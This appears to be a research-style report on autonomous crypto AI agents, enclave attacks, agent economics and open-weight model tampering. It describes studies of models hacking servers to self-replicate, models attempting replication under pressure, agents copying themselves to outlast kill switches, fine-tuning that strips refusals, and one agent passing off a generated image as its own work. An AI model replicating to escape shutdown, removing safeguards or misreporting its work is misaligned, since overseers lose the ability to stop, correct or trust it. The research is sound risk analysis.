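That description covers who controlled the money, but not who controlled the computer. If Freysa's refusals were binding, its creators could not simply pay themselves from the pool, but they might still have been able to turn off the program that read the messages. Hu and Rong don't identify who ran the model or the server, so we can't tell from their account whether anyone could switch it off. Freysa also shows that removing human control over a decision gives outsiders a reason to try to manipulate the model that makes it, since a successful argument was enough to move the money.

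### Suzuki's agent on a test network

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) gives the most precise account of what a blockchain can and cannot protect, using a much smaller agent. Suzuki, a researcher at Hokkaido University, wanted others to be able to verify that an agent acting today is the same one that acted yesterday, and that its operator hasn't quietly replaced the model. Suzuki generates the agent's weights from its private key, so a given key always produces the same weights. A program on Solana stores a fingerprint of these weights and checks it at every step. The agent runs on Solana's devnet, a public test network whose currency has no monetary value.

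The neural network takes five numbers as input, updates an internal state of sixteen numbers and produces five numbers as output. Two equations describe it:

new state = clamp(A × inputs + B × previous state)

outputs = C × new state

"Clamp" means that any value above 1 becomes 1 and any value below −1 becomes −1. A, B and C are grids of weights with 16 × 5, 16 × 16 and 5 × 16 entries, for a total of 416 weights, compared with 70 billion in Truth Terminal's model. Suzuki's weights are effectively random because nobody trained them. The network cannot read a message or plan a purchase, so it tests what a blockchain can enforce but provides little evidence about whether a capable agent could run this way.

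At each step, the operator's computer runs the network and makes a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the blockchain confirm the calculation without access to the weights. This takes about 39 seconds on one graphics card. The computer signs the result with the agent's private key and submits it. The program on Solana accepts the step only if the proof and signature are valid, the weights match the stored fingerprint, and the step continues from the last accepted state.

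One agent completed 166 steps in 2.36 days without a rejection. The operator's software restarted twice, once after a network outage, and the agent resumed from its recorded state. In separate tests, the program rejected substituted weights and replays of old steps. Suzuki scripted these attacks while holding the agent's key. The tests show that the checks work against those particular attempts, while protection against anyone without the key depends on the cryptography.

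On 2 August 2026 Suzuki permanently gave up the authority to upgrade the programs. Nobody can now change the rules they enforce or correct any mistakes. In one program, a stranger who obtains a copy of an agent's registration proof can submit it first and prevent the real owner from registering. Suzuki describes a simple repair, but it would require a new program.

The frozen program cannot start a step by itself. In the version with its own budget, the agent needs four things from outside:

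- **A working blockchain.** The operator of Solana's test network may reset it.
- **Funds.** The program deducts a charge at each step, and the agent cannot continue once its account is empty.
- **A computer to make the proofs.** This machine also holds the private key, in unencrypted form.
- **A signed data feed.** The five input numbers must carry the signature of a source recorded when the agent was registered.

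The operator controls the computer, which they own, and the data source, which is chosen by whoever registers the agent. The operator can therefore stop the agent by closing a program on one machine, or take it over by using its key. However, the operator cannot withdraw money from the agent's budget account, because the program has no instruction for this, and cannot pass off other weights as the registered ones.

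Spore.fun hides the key from the operator but relies on the processor's manufacturer to keep the enclave secure. Suzuki's agent uses proofs that don't depend on an enclave, but the operator has the key. Suzuki suggests dividing the key among several machines in future so that none of them holds all of it. Using the same proofs for a language model would be much harder, because Suzuki expects the work of producing them to grow almost in proportion to the size of the calculation.

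| Part of the system | Spore.fun | Freysa | Suzuki's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides | A language model with a memory | An AI that judged attempts at persuasion | A network of 416 untrained weights |
| Private key | Inside an enclave | Hu and Rong don't specify | On the operator's computer |
| Rules on the blockchain | Contracts for tokens and trading | Rules for the prize pool | A program that nobody can change |
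| Where it runs | Phala's enclaves | Hu and Rong don't specify | One computer that makes the proofs |
| Source of money | Sales of its own token | A prize pool | Test currency with no monetary value |
| Who can stop it | The developers, with a kill switch | Unclear | The operator |

### Can anyone open the enclave?

According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, customers expect an enclave to keep their data private and their computations correct on a server they don't control. In autumn 2025, researchers published several attacks that broke these protections on Intel and AMD server processors.

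The attackers fitted a device between the processor and its memory. The equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). The memory was encrypted, but the same data at the same location always produced the same encrypted text, and these patterns revealed secrets. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two of the attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, to this weakness and concludes that fixing it requires changes to the hardware.

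In some cases, the TEE.fail researchers extracted the keys that processors use to sign attestations, even from fully updated machines. With such a key, an attacker can run a program outside an enclave and produce an attestation that it is inside one. The researchers used the same keys to get around Nvidia's protection for AI workloads. The owner of a rented machine could use these methods to read an agent's wallet key and take its money, or to run an altered agent that still looks genuine to investors. The methods give power to whoever has the machine, who may be a stranger, but they don't restore the builder's ability to switch the agent off.

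Intel and AMD do not design their enclaves to resist such physical attacks. An engineer at Ritual, a company that builds on enclaves, reviews the consequences in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. TEE.fail took about 15 minutes, and a related attack called WireTap took less than 45, but both required access to the machine. A large data centre has armed guards and biometric locks, so an outsider would struggle to install the device. A decentralised compute market that accepts machines from anyone has no such protection, because the person hosting the agent may also be the attacker.

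Guards don't help against every attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only method for extracting a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors, EPYC Milan. The result applies only to that generation, but it shows that an enclave can fail even if nobody touches the hardware.

The 2025 attacks affected some of the systems these agents use. Researchers demonstrated them against several enclave networks, including Phala, and got a forged attestation past Automata, a service that checks attestations on blockchains and that ElizaOS relies on. The Ritual engineer reports no theft from a working agent. However, every network that published a response either already controlled who could run a machine or added such controls afterwards. A network can make its enclaves safer by admitting only owners it has checked, but those owners are then easier to find,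 and somebody can refuse a machine.

Keeping an agent running also conflicts with keeping its key secret. If several owners run the same program, a single honest one can reveal tampering because that owner's result will differ from the others. But each additional owner is another person who might extract the key. An agent that puts its full key on many machines therefore becomes harder to turn off but easier to rob. Dividing the key among the machines avoids this, but the engineer warns that it makes the system slower and more expensive.

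### Automated or unstoppable?

Allen and colleagues don't think that a wallet makes an agent any harder to shut down, but they warn that combining AI agents with decentralisation and cryptocurrency could create "unstoppable autonomous agents". These views are consistent because a wallet is only one part of that combination. They don't say how close anyone has come to building the other parts, and they call for research into which of these threats are realistic.

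Their account of trusted computing distinguishes three properties: confidentiality, which keeps secrets hidden; integrity, which prevents tampering; and availability, which keeps a system running. Enclaves are meant to provide confidentiality and integrity. Blockchains provide integrity and, at their best, excellent availability; Bitcoin has run for well over a decade without a major outage. But they don't keep data secret by default, and one of Hu and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that blockchains cannot run AI agents directly. A self-sovereign agent needs all three properties for its key, its program and its model. If its key is in an enclave and its money is on a blockchain, its model is still on a machine that somebody can turn off.

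Hu and colleagues write that an agent could run forever if it kept paying for decentralised computing. But a game developer interviewed for their study said that most current agents collapse once someone cuts off their data feeds or their access to online services. Another interviewee said that even if someone stops an agent, it is very difficult to prove that it won't start again. A kill switch stops the copy on one machine, but the agent may already have moved to another.

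## Are the agents in use autonomous and self-supporting?

Researchers who examined agents from projects that sell tokens found few that clearly act without human help, and little evidence that any of them earns enough to keep itself running. An agent that nobody can switch off still has to pay for a computer, and it has to start again elsewhere when that computer goes offline. The projects often present their agents as independent traders that could do both.

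### Who does the trading?

Yu and colleagues started with about 1,900 cryptocurrency projects that were labelled as AI and had a traded token between October 2024 and November 2025, then added companies that had raised venture capital. They classed 1,035 of these as investment agents, meaning projects that work with financial services on a public blockchain, exist mainly to invest or give investment advice, and advertise their use of AI. They then picked ten to study more closely, favouring those with the most users or the most valuable tokens.

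Only three of the ten actively traded a pool of money: Axelrod (which runs on Virtuals), the ai16z agent, and Alpha Arena, a live contest in which language models trade with the organiser's funds. Two more followed passive strategies, such as placing deposits where they earn a yield. The other five gave advice or simulated trades. TrueNorth, for example, suggests trades and can carry them out through the user's wallet only after the user approves.

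A public wallet doesn't reveal who signs its transactions, so at most three of the ten were trading autonomously. We also can't infer that 30% of the 1,035 projects trade, because the ten were not a random sample. An identifiable team or DAO runs each of the ten, so the sample leaves out anonymous agents.

Platform developers described the agents similarly in interviews. ElizaOS's team said that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight and specialised information. The Virtuals team said that most agents on its platform make only basic calls to outside services, and that the successful ones had founders who knew how to trade. Both teams have a commercial interest in making agents sound capable, which makes these admissions somewhat more credible.

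The researchers have ties to the industry too. Yu and Sui work at Pantera Capital, a cryptocurrency investment firm, and Zhao works at Ava Labs, which develops a blockchain. These ties give them little reason to exaggerate the failures but may affect how they explain them, since they attribute the poor results to an immature market rather than to a flaw in the platforms' design.

### Who made the money?

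Yu and colleagues also estimated profits for the treasuries and token holders of eleven agents on Solana. They left out agents on Virtuals because purchases there pass through VIRTUAL, which makes it hard to tie a holder's gains to a particular agent.

They treated a rise in a wallet's daily balance as a purchase at that day's price, and a fall as a sale. They matched each sale with the oldest unsold purchase and valued the remaining tokens at the current price. Suppose someone buys 100 tokens at $1 and another 100 at $3, then sells 100 at $2, and the price ends at 50 cents. The sale counts against the $1 purchase and yields a gain of $100. The remaining tokens cost $300 and are worth $50, a loss of $250, so the holder has lost $150 overall.

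By this method, the treasuries were up $34.3 million at the latest count, while the 925,323 wallets that had held the tokens were down $191.7 million in total. About 62% of the wallets had lost money. Among the 259,016 that had made a profit, the top 1% (2,590 wallets, or 0.28% of all holders) took 81.4% of all gains, worth $1.81 billion.

These figures imply total gains of about $2.2 billion and total losses of about $2.4 billion. Most of the money holders lost therefore seems to have gone to other holders, probably those who bought early and sold in time, rather than to the agents. The median holder of ai16z's token lost only $3.93, and the median holder of Truth Terminal's lost one cent.

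Most of the $191.7 million net loss comes from one project. Holders of Aiccelerate DAO's token made up about 1% of the wallets but lost roughly $166 million, an average of $16,614 each. A single wallet accounts for $56.7 million of that. The method cannot distinguish purchases from gifts or transfers, so some of the loss could come from free tokens that were valued near the peak of the market. Without Aiccelerate, the net loss would be about $26 million.

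Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* that none of this shows how well the agents trade. Holders gain or lose depending on when they buy and sell the token, and a treasury's value depends on the assets it holds. A past gain also doesn't mean that the money is still there to pay for computing. By 30 November 2025, the ai16z agent's treasury had fallen from its peak of $23 million to $138,957. Truth Terminal's treasury held $17,485, and the treasury of AIXBT, an agent that posts trading suggestions, held $3,393.

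### Four levels of independence

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe four levels between an ordinary agent and one that could outlast its operator.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks, using a sponsor's accounts, computers and money | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its credentials |
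| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold and spend its own money, and earn enough to cover its costs | The company behind its one machine or account shuts it out |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Rent new machines, move its keys and memory there, and resume without help | Others remove copies faster than new ones start, or its way of earning money disappears |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revise its own strategy and code, test the changes and undo those that fail | In practice, no single party |

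A level 2 agent needs no human sponsor, but even with plenty of money it can disappear if its host closes its account. Qu and colleagues therefore call an agent fully self-sovereign only at level 4.

### The break-even condition

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue over some period at least equals its operating cost:

expected revenue ≥ model + tools + cloud machines + transaction fees + failed attempts

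Qu and colleagues mention figures for both the cost of running an agent and what one can earn. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported that an agent using its M2.5 model could run for about $1 an hour. A developer reported on LinkedIn that an agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about ten cents a post.

At $1 an hour, running the model continuously for a week would cost $168, leaving $32 of the $200 income. If tools, fees and failed attempts cost another $5 a day, the agent would lose $3 a week. The cost and income figures also come from different systems, and one good week doesn't establish a steady income. An agent that publishes thousands of posts could easily lose its income if the site that pays for them changes its rules.

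Qu and colleagues respond to such doubts by arguing that an agent need not be profitable all the time or at every kind of work. It could run only when it has a paying job. At $1 an hour, running for 40 hours would cost $40, rather than $168 for a full week.

Savings can also keep an unprofitable agent running. At a cost of $168 a week, AIXBT's $3,393 would last 20 weeks. The ai16z agent's $138,957 would last nearly 16 years if it could sell its holdings at their listed value. An agent that received a windfall when its token was popular could keep running after its operator lost interest, without meeting the break-even condition. Break-even is therefore a good test of whether an agent is economically useful, but a weaker test of whether it will stop.

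### The persistence condition

To reach level 3, a group of copies must start new ones faster than others can remove them. Suppose 100 copies are running, and each day 10% of them start another copy while outsiders remove 12%. The group shrinks by 2% a day, leaving about 82 copies after ten days and half the original number after about 35. If the two rates were swapped, the group would double in about 35 days.

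Averages are less reliable for small groups. Even at the favourable rates, if copying and removal happen independently, a single agent's line has an 83% chance of eventually dying out, because somebody may remove the agent before it copies itself. Starting with ten copies would reduce that chance to 16%. But removals may not be independent, since one cloud company could remove every copy on its machines at once.

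An agent must also pay for any copies it makes. If it keeps the full $32 a week and must give each copy one week's running costs, $168, to get started, it would need more than five weeks to save for one copy. At that rate, every 100 running agents would produce roughly 2.7 new copies a day, so outsiders could shrink the group by removing 3% of it a day.

Qu and colleagues expect that early versions would probably either use one wallet for all copies or send part of each copy's surplus to the developer, because these arrangements make the agent worth building. A shared wallet would let the developer hinder the copies by emptying it. Taking part of the surplus would leave the copies independent but slow their growth.

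### Earning money from real work

Qu and colleagues rely on the Remote Labor Index for evidence that agents struggle to earn money. The index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients once paid people to do. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and software. Professionals spent over 6,000 hours on the projects, and their work was worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $583 per project. Human judges compare each AI result with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

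Qu and colleagues use a figure of 2.5%, which was the best agent's score when Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* introduced the test in 2025. That figure is badly out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

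We can put these scores into the break-even condition. If an agent attempts typical projects and clients pay the full $583 only for acceptable work, its average income per attempt is $583 multiplied by the automation rate. The Center for AI Safety also set a spending limit for each model, which gives a rough upper bound on the cost of running it.

| Model | Automation rate | Average income per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
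|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $36 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $49 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $92 | $150 |

All three would lose money if they spent up to the limit, although they may often spend less. At 41.3%, Fable 5.2 would bring in an average of $241 per attempt, leaving a surplus of $91 even if each attempt cost $150. On these assumptions, the best agents moved from a likely loss to a likely profit within 2026.

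The assumptions are generous because clients might pay much less for work they know an AI can do, and the agent may succeed mainly on the cheaper projects. In the test, the agent also receives the client's instructions and files, whereas an independent agent would have to find clients, persuade them to hire it and collect payment.

An unsupervised agent also has to judge whether its work is good enough to deliver. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to overrate their own output, and that adding a second agent as a critic improved the results but didn't solve the problem. When the researchers tried to replace the human judges with an AI, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the humans did. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator in place of a rendering of its own crude 3D model. A judge had to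 open the 3D model to notice this.

The newest models do less well on other tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 is also not worth its price for many tasks, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026).

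Even a profitable agent would depend on its model's developer, because every model in the table runs on its developer's servers, as does Fable 5.2. This makes the results hard to use as evidence of independence. A self-sovereign agent would be safer with an open-weight model, but the Center for AI Safety's results don't include one.

A coding test offers an indirect comparison. In August, Ruby on Rails (2026), an open-source project for building websites, scored twelve models. The open-weight Kimi K3 reached 90%, level with Fable 5 and just behind the leader, Claude Opus 5, at 92%. Another open-weight model, GLM 5.2, scored 67%. Kimi K3 may therefore be able to earn money from programming, but its score is much weaker evidence of its ability in design or animation. Even Fable 5, which did equally well at coding, failed most of the freelance projects.

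### Earning money from trading

Trading seems better suited to an agent on a blockchain because it doesn't require finding clients. But in the 2025 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues review, most language models failed to beat buying shares and holding them for four months.

Naja and colleagues report newer results from Hygentra, the company they work for, which sells trading agents. Its four agents closed 2,627 positions between February and August 2026 and made an average of 0.050% per trade after fees. At that rate, a typical $10,000 position would earn $5, so an agent would need about 34 such trades a week to cover $168. Results varied widely between agents. One made 0.836% per trade, while the busiest, with 57% of the trades, lost 0.043%.

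Only 18% of the positions involved real orders. The company simulated the rest against live prices, so the results may omit some trading costs, such as the effect of a large order on the price. People designed the strategies and risk limits, and the agents used a hosted model. For nearly two weeks in August, a configuration setting disabled the software's automatic exits from trades. Naja and colleagues explicitly say their results aren't evidence of unsupervised autonomy, and they don't present the profit as proof of a lasting advantage.

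### Can an agent copy itself?

Researchers tested parts of the process in 2025. Pan and colleagues gave an open-weight model direct access to a second machine, and it set up a working copy of itself in 70% of attempts. Black and colleagues tested the necessary skills separately, including obtaining resources and remaining in place afterwards. Given ten tries, their best model succeeded at least once more than half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but they never asked it to complete the whole sequence.

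Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested more of the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, telling agents to break into a test server and install a working copy of a model and its harness there. Four open-weight Qwen models from Alibaba succeeded in 0% to 33% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% and GPT-5.4 in 33%, but both installed a Qwen model because they had no access to their own weights.

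These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. The largest Qwen model refused 77 of 124 times, and counting those runs as failures reduces its success rate from 19% to 7%. However, the tests used models from early 2026 or before, and success rates had risen quickly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, had a success rate of only 6% on the same task.

In one demonstration, an agent received a single instruction and spread to three more machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes, as each new copy attacked the next machine. The researchers then stopped the experiment. They had supplied machines with suitable processors, given each one a simple weakness and no defences, and arranged for every copy to find its next target. The agent didn't have to search the internet for a usable machine or avoid anyone trying to remove it.

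An agent with money could rent a machine instead of breaking into one, so the second half of the test, installing a working copy, is more informative for such an agent. Qwen3.6-27B gained full control of the server in 58% of runs and had a copy working in 33%, so it completed the installation in a little over half of the runs where it gained control. Some agents in the experiment downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead of copying it across. An agent built on a popular open-weight model may therefore need to move only its harness, memory and keys.

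*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review published in October, calls the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" and conflicting. It examines the studies by Pan and Black and finds a substantial gap between performing the component tasks and replicating under realistic conditions. Air and colleagues narrow this gap by showing that one agent can perform several of these tasks in sequence. They do not establish whether an agent could acquire its own machines, escape detection and keep its copies running.

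They also measured only whether agents can copy themselves when told to, not whether they would choose to. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when given access to a computer cluster and put under operational pressure.

### Which level have agents reached?

Most agents that researchers have documented are at level 1. Qu and colleagues count Truth Terminal as a partial form of self-sovereign agent, which seems too generous for a bot whose operator controlled its wallet and code. The ai16z agent had a large treasury, but outsiders can't tell whether it made its own trades.

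Spore.fun came closest to level 2, since its original agent kept running for months on money from its token. Its agents also reproduced, which is part of level 3, but only with engineers' help, and the developers could still switch them off. Qu and colleagues note that most such projects depend on selling joke tokens, so a change in one platform's rules can end their income.

No agent has reached Level 3 or 4 outside staged tests. The agents in Air and colleagues' experiment could copy themselves, but researchers supplied the machines and the agents earned nothing. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. They consider adaptation a serious obstacle, because an agent that rewrites its own instructions or memory can damage its existing abilities.

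A builder also can't simply combine the best results from the separate tests. Fable 5.2 has the strongest record in freelance work, but it can't copy its weights to another machine because Anthropic keeps them private. Qwen3.6-27B can copy itself and run on a single rented processor, but nobody has shown that it could earn enough to pay the rent.

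## What changes when anyone can modify the model and the agent software?

An operator who has a model's weights can change what the model will do without asking its developer, and can alter an open-source harness just as easily. Both changes are cheap. A determined operator can remove the safeguards that developers have built into open-weight models so far, although researchers have found ways to make this somewhat harder.

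### What a downloader can do

A company that offers its model through an API chooses which version runs, filters inputs and outputs, and keeps records. Some companies let customers retrain a model, but they can inspect the training examples, and the retrained model stays on their servers.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain the model on any examples they like, or merge it with another, for instance by averaging the weights of two versions of the same model. They can also compress it by storing each weight less precisely. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 13.5 at 4 bits, so it can fit on a Mac Mini. If the developer supplied a separate program to block harmful requests, the downloader can leave it out. If they run the model on their own machine, nobody else sees what they ask it to do.

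Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can't take back a model once its weights are released. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't do that for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month.

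Modified models also pass from one person to another. One person may retrain a model, a second may merge it with another model and a third may compress it, perhaps in three different countries, and any of them can add a hidden behaviour. An operator who picks a popular variant for an agent may not know who altered it or how. Casper and colleagues report that people have retrained thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

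### Retraining with LoRA

Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory, because the training software has to store several extra numbers for each weight it changes. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this memory use by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small correction to add to them.

A language model consists mostly of large grids of weights. A grid with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights, and full retraining finds a separate change for each one. The simplest form of LoRA, called rank 1, trains only one number for each row and one for each column. It changes each weight by the product of its row's number and its column's number, so 8,192 trained numbers determine all 16.8 million changes.

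Rank 8 adds together eight of these patterns, each with its own row and column numbers. It trains 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% of the grid. In symbols:

new grid = original grid + B × A

Here B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Every weight in the grid can still change, but the changes must together be a combination of eight patterns.

This is why a hobbyist can adjust a model on one graphics processor. The correction is also easy to share because it is small. At 16 bits per number, the correction for this grid is 131 kilobytes, compared with 33.6 megabytes for the grid itself. Anyone who already has the model can add the correction to it.

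### How well safeguards survive

Developers usually make a model safer by training it to refuse dangerous requests. That training only adjusts the weights, so further training can adjust them again.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm such modification does. They took 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had published defences against tampering, and modified each in nine ways, some malicious and others imitating ordinary customisation. They tried 40 settings for each pairing of a model and a modification. They scored responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. Because a modification can also make a model less capable, they counted only those that lowered its score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%.

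Every model reached a score above 0.74 under at least one modification. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. LoRA did almost as much damage as full retraining, averaging 0.81 compared with 0.82. In a smaller set of tests on larger models, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama reached 0.93, so size alone does not seem to protect a model. The study didn't include the largest open-weight models, which are many times bigger and would take far more hardware to retrain.

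Training on harmless data also weakened the safeguards. One 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 0.35 after such training. This figure probably overstates the danger to a careful operator, because the researchers kept the most harmful result from the 40 settings they tried. An attacker would look for the most harmful setting, but an operator customising a model has no reason to.

The defences helped little. One, TAR, lowered the same Llama model's worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's result on the knowledge test from 45% to about 18%. Another, Booster, reduced one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attack. Against the full attack, scores stayed at 0.82 or higher for every version of both defences.

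Casper and colleagues, two of whom also worked on TamperBench, describe the same pattern in earlier research. Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attack such defences, the best ones fail after several hundred training steps (a step is one small adjustment of the weights).

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better, at least in some fields. In experiments from 2025, O'Brien and colleagues filtered out documents about biological threats, using less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The resulting model knew much less about the subject and resisted thousands of steps of retraining. But OpenAI's researchers found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, also caution that thousands of steps may take only minutes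 and cost tens of dollars. An attacker would still have to find suitable training material, and nobody knows how hard that would be. TamperBench tested models that had learned to refuse, so it doesn't settle how well filtering works.

Developers of open-weight models have published little about any of these methods. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025. The documentation for six models mentioned filtering or selecting data for safety, only that for gpt-oss reported tests of the model after malicious retraining, and none mentioned training to resist tampering. The developers may have done more than they reported.

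Some models have few safeguards to remove. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, tasks in offensive hacking and hazardous biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, was less critical, finding that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models but might resist hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models.

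Prompts can also get past the safeguards of closed models. The Next Web reports that the research group FAR.AI found hundreds that worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developers of closed models can block such a prompt for all users once they know of it, but developers of open models cannot do this for copies that other people run.

### Sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues list sixteen technical problems that researchers would need to solve to manage these risks. They fall into five groups.

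| Group | Open problems | State of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering can prevent; how to filter across languages, media and model sizes; whether dangerous abilities can arise from harmless data | Promising for whole scientific fields, weaker for general habits such as toxicity |
| Tamper-resistant training | How to make a model forget lastingly; how to give it false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects; how to stop it from using harmful information it looks up | The best defences last several hundred steps under outside attack |
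| Tampering tests | How to build a rigorous benchmark; which modifications reveal the worst case; which attacks and defences are worth testing; how to test thousands of models | Few developers report any tests; TamperBench offers a shared method |
| Staged release | How to stop users from reconstructing layers that the developer withholds; how to make split models fast and cheap; whether hardware locks or encryption are practical | Encryption methods handle tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than a modern model has |
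| Tracing | How to make watermarks last; how to work out which model descends from which; how to prove the way a developer trained a model | Compression, retraining or merging can erase current watermarks |

A staged release gives a developer time to watch how people use a model before publishing all of it. Once the weights are public, only data filtering and tamper-resistant training still offer any protection, because their effects are part of the model. Information from tests and tracing could help a website such as Hugging Face find dangerous variants, but checking every pair of models on the site would take millions of comparisons.

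### Changing the harness

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model had learned little about biological threats, but it answered questions on them well when the researchers gave it a relevant textbook or paper. An agent with a search tool can collect such documents itself. For some purposes, adding a tool to the harness could therefore make up for knowledge that the developer kept out of the weights.

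Hu and Rong go further and call the harness the main determinant of how an agent behaves. They argue for this but don't measure it, and it can't be true of every ability, since more tools don't make a weak model a good programmer. The claim is more convincing for what an agent is allowed to do. For example, an OpenClaw agent might draft emails and wait for its operator to approve them. Switching to another model of similar ability may change how the drafts read, but the agent will still wait. If the operator instead keeps the model, deletes the approval step and connects a wallet, the agent can send messages and spend money unsupervised.

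Besides editing the instructions, operators can install add-ons written by other people. An add-on may give the agent new tools or change what it reads before each decision, and some are malicious. Operators can also fork the harness, which means developing their own copy of the code, as the makers of Nano Claw did. A fork can drop one of the original project's safety checks, and it does not receive later security fixes to the original unless somebody copies them over.

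Spore.fun's agents changed the agent software themselves, so their offspring could run the same model but differ in how often they posted, the style of their prompts and how much tradable money they required.

### What a safety certificate covers

An inspector who certifies an agent as safe has tested one model with one set of instructions and tools. If the harness has ten optional add-ons, an operator can combine them in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and the more than 90 plugins in ElizaOS's registry allow over 10²⁷ combinations. Most would behave much alike, so nobody needs to test them all, but the inspector can't know in advance which ones matter, such as one that includes an add-on that reads private files and another that posts online.

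Hu and Rong expect forks to multiply faster than any certification or licensing scheme can track, though they don't count the forks. Their argument is still sound for operators who don't want to be inspected, since they can change the agent the day after the test.

An honest operator can use attestation to prove that the certified code is still running. But any update changes the code's fingerprint, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the operator corrected a spelling mistake or removed a spending limit. TamperBench found that even retraining a model for a harmless purpose can weaken its refusals, so an inspector would have to test the model again after an update that wasn't meant to affect safety.

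Results for one family of models also don't reliably predict results for another. In TamperBench, Qwen3 models given their developer's later training were generally less harmful after tampering than versions without it. Llama 3 models given the later training were generally more harmful, partly because it had made them better at answering questions of any kind.

### How far open models lag behind

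A modified model's abilities limit how dangerous or useful it can be, and the most capable models are still closed. The usual way to measure the gap is to find when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score.

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged by four months on average since January, as measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gave newer figures on 3 December, based on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had set 64 days before Moonshot released the weights. By 3 December that score was 93 days old. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind.

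Raschka's series doesn't show the gap steadily closing. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. The lag depends on when companies release their models, so a single release can change it by months.

Open-weight models trail closed models in hacking by four to seven months, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks with no active defenders. It matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in October, for the newer GLM-5.3.

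| What the test covers | Source | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| General ability | Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| General ability | Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |
| Hacking | AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking | Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

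Epoch AI's figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which came out in June. It was about as good at hacking as a closed model from February, but only about as capable overall as one from the previous December. Because these findings conflict, it is safer to say that the lag is usually two to seven months than to say where it is longest.

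An average lag is also a poor guide to sudden advances. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon an open-weight model will match the large jump in hacking ability that it saw in two closed models in April 2026. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest closed models.

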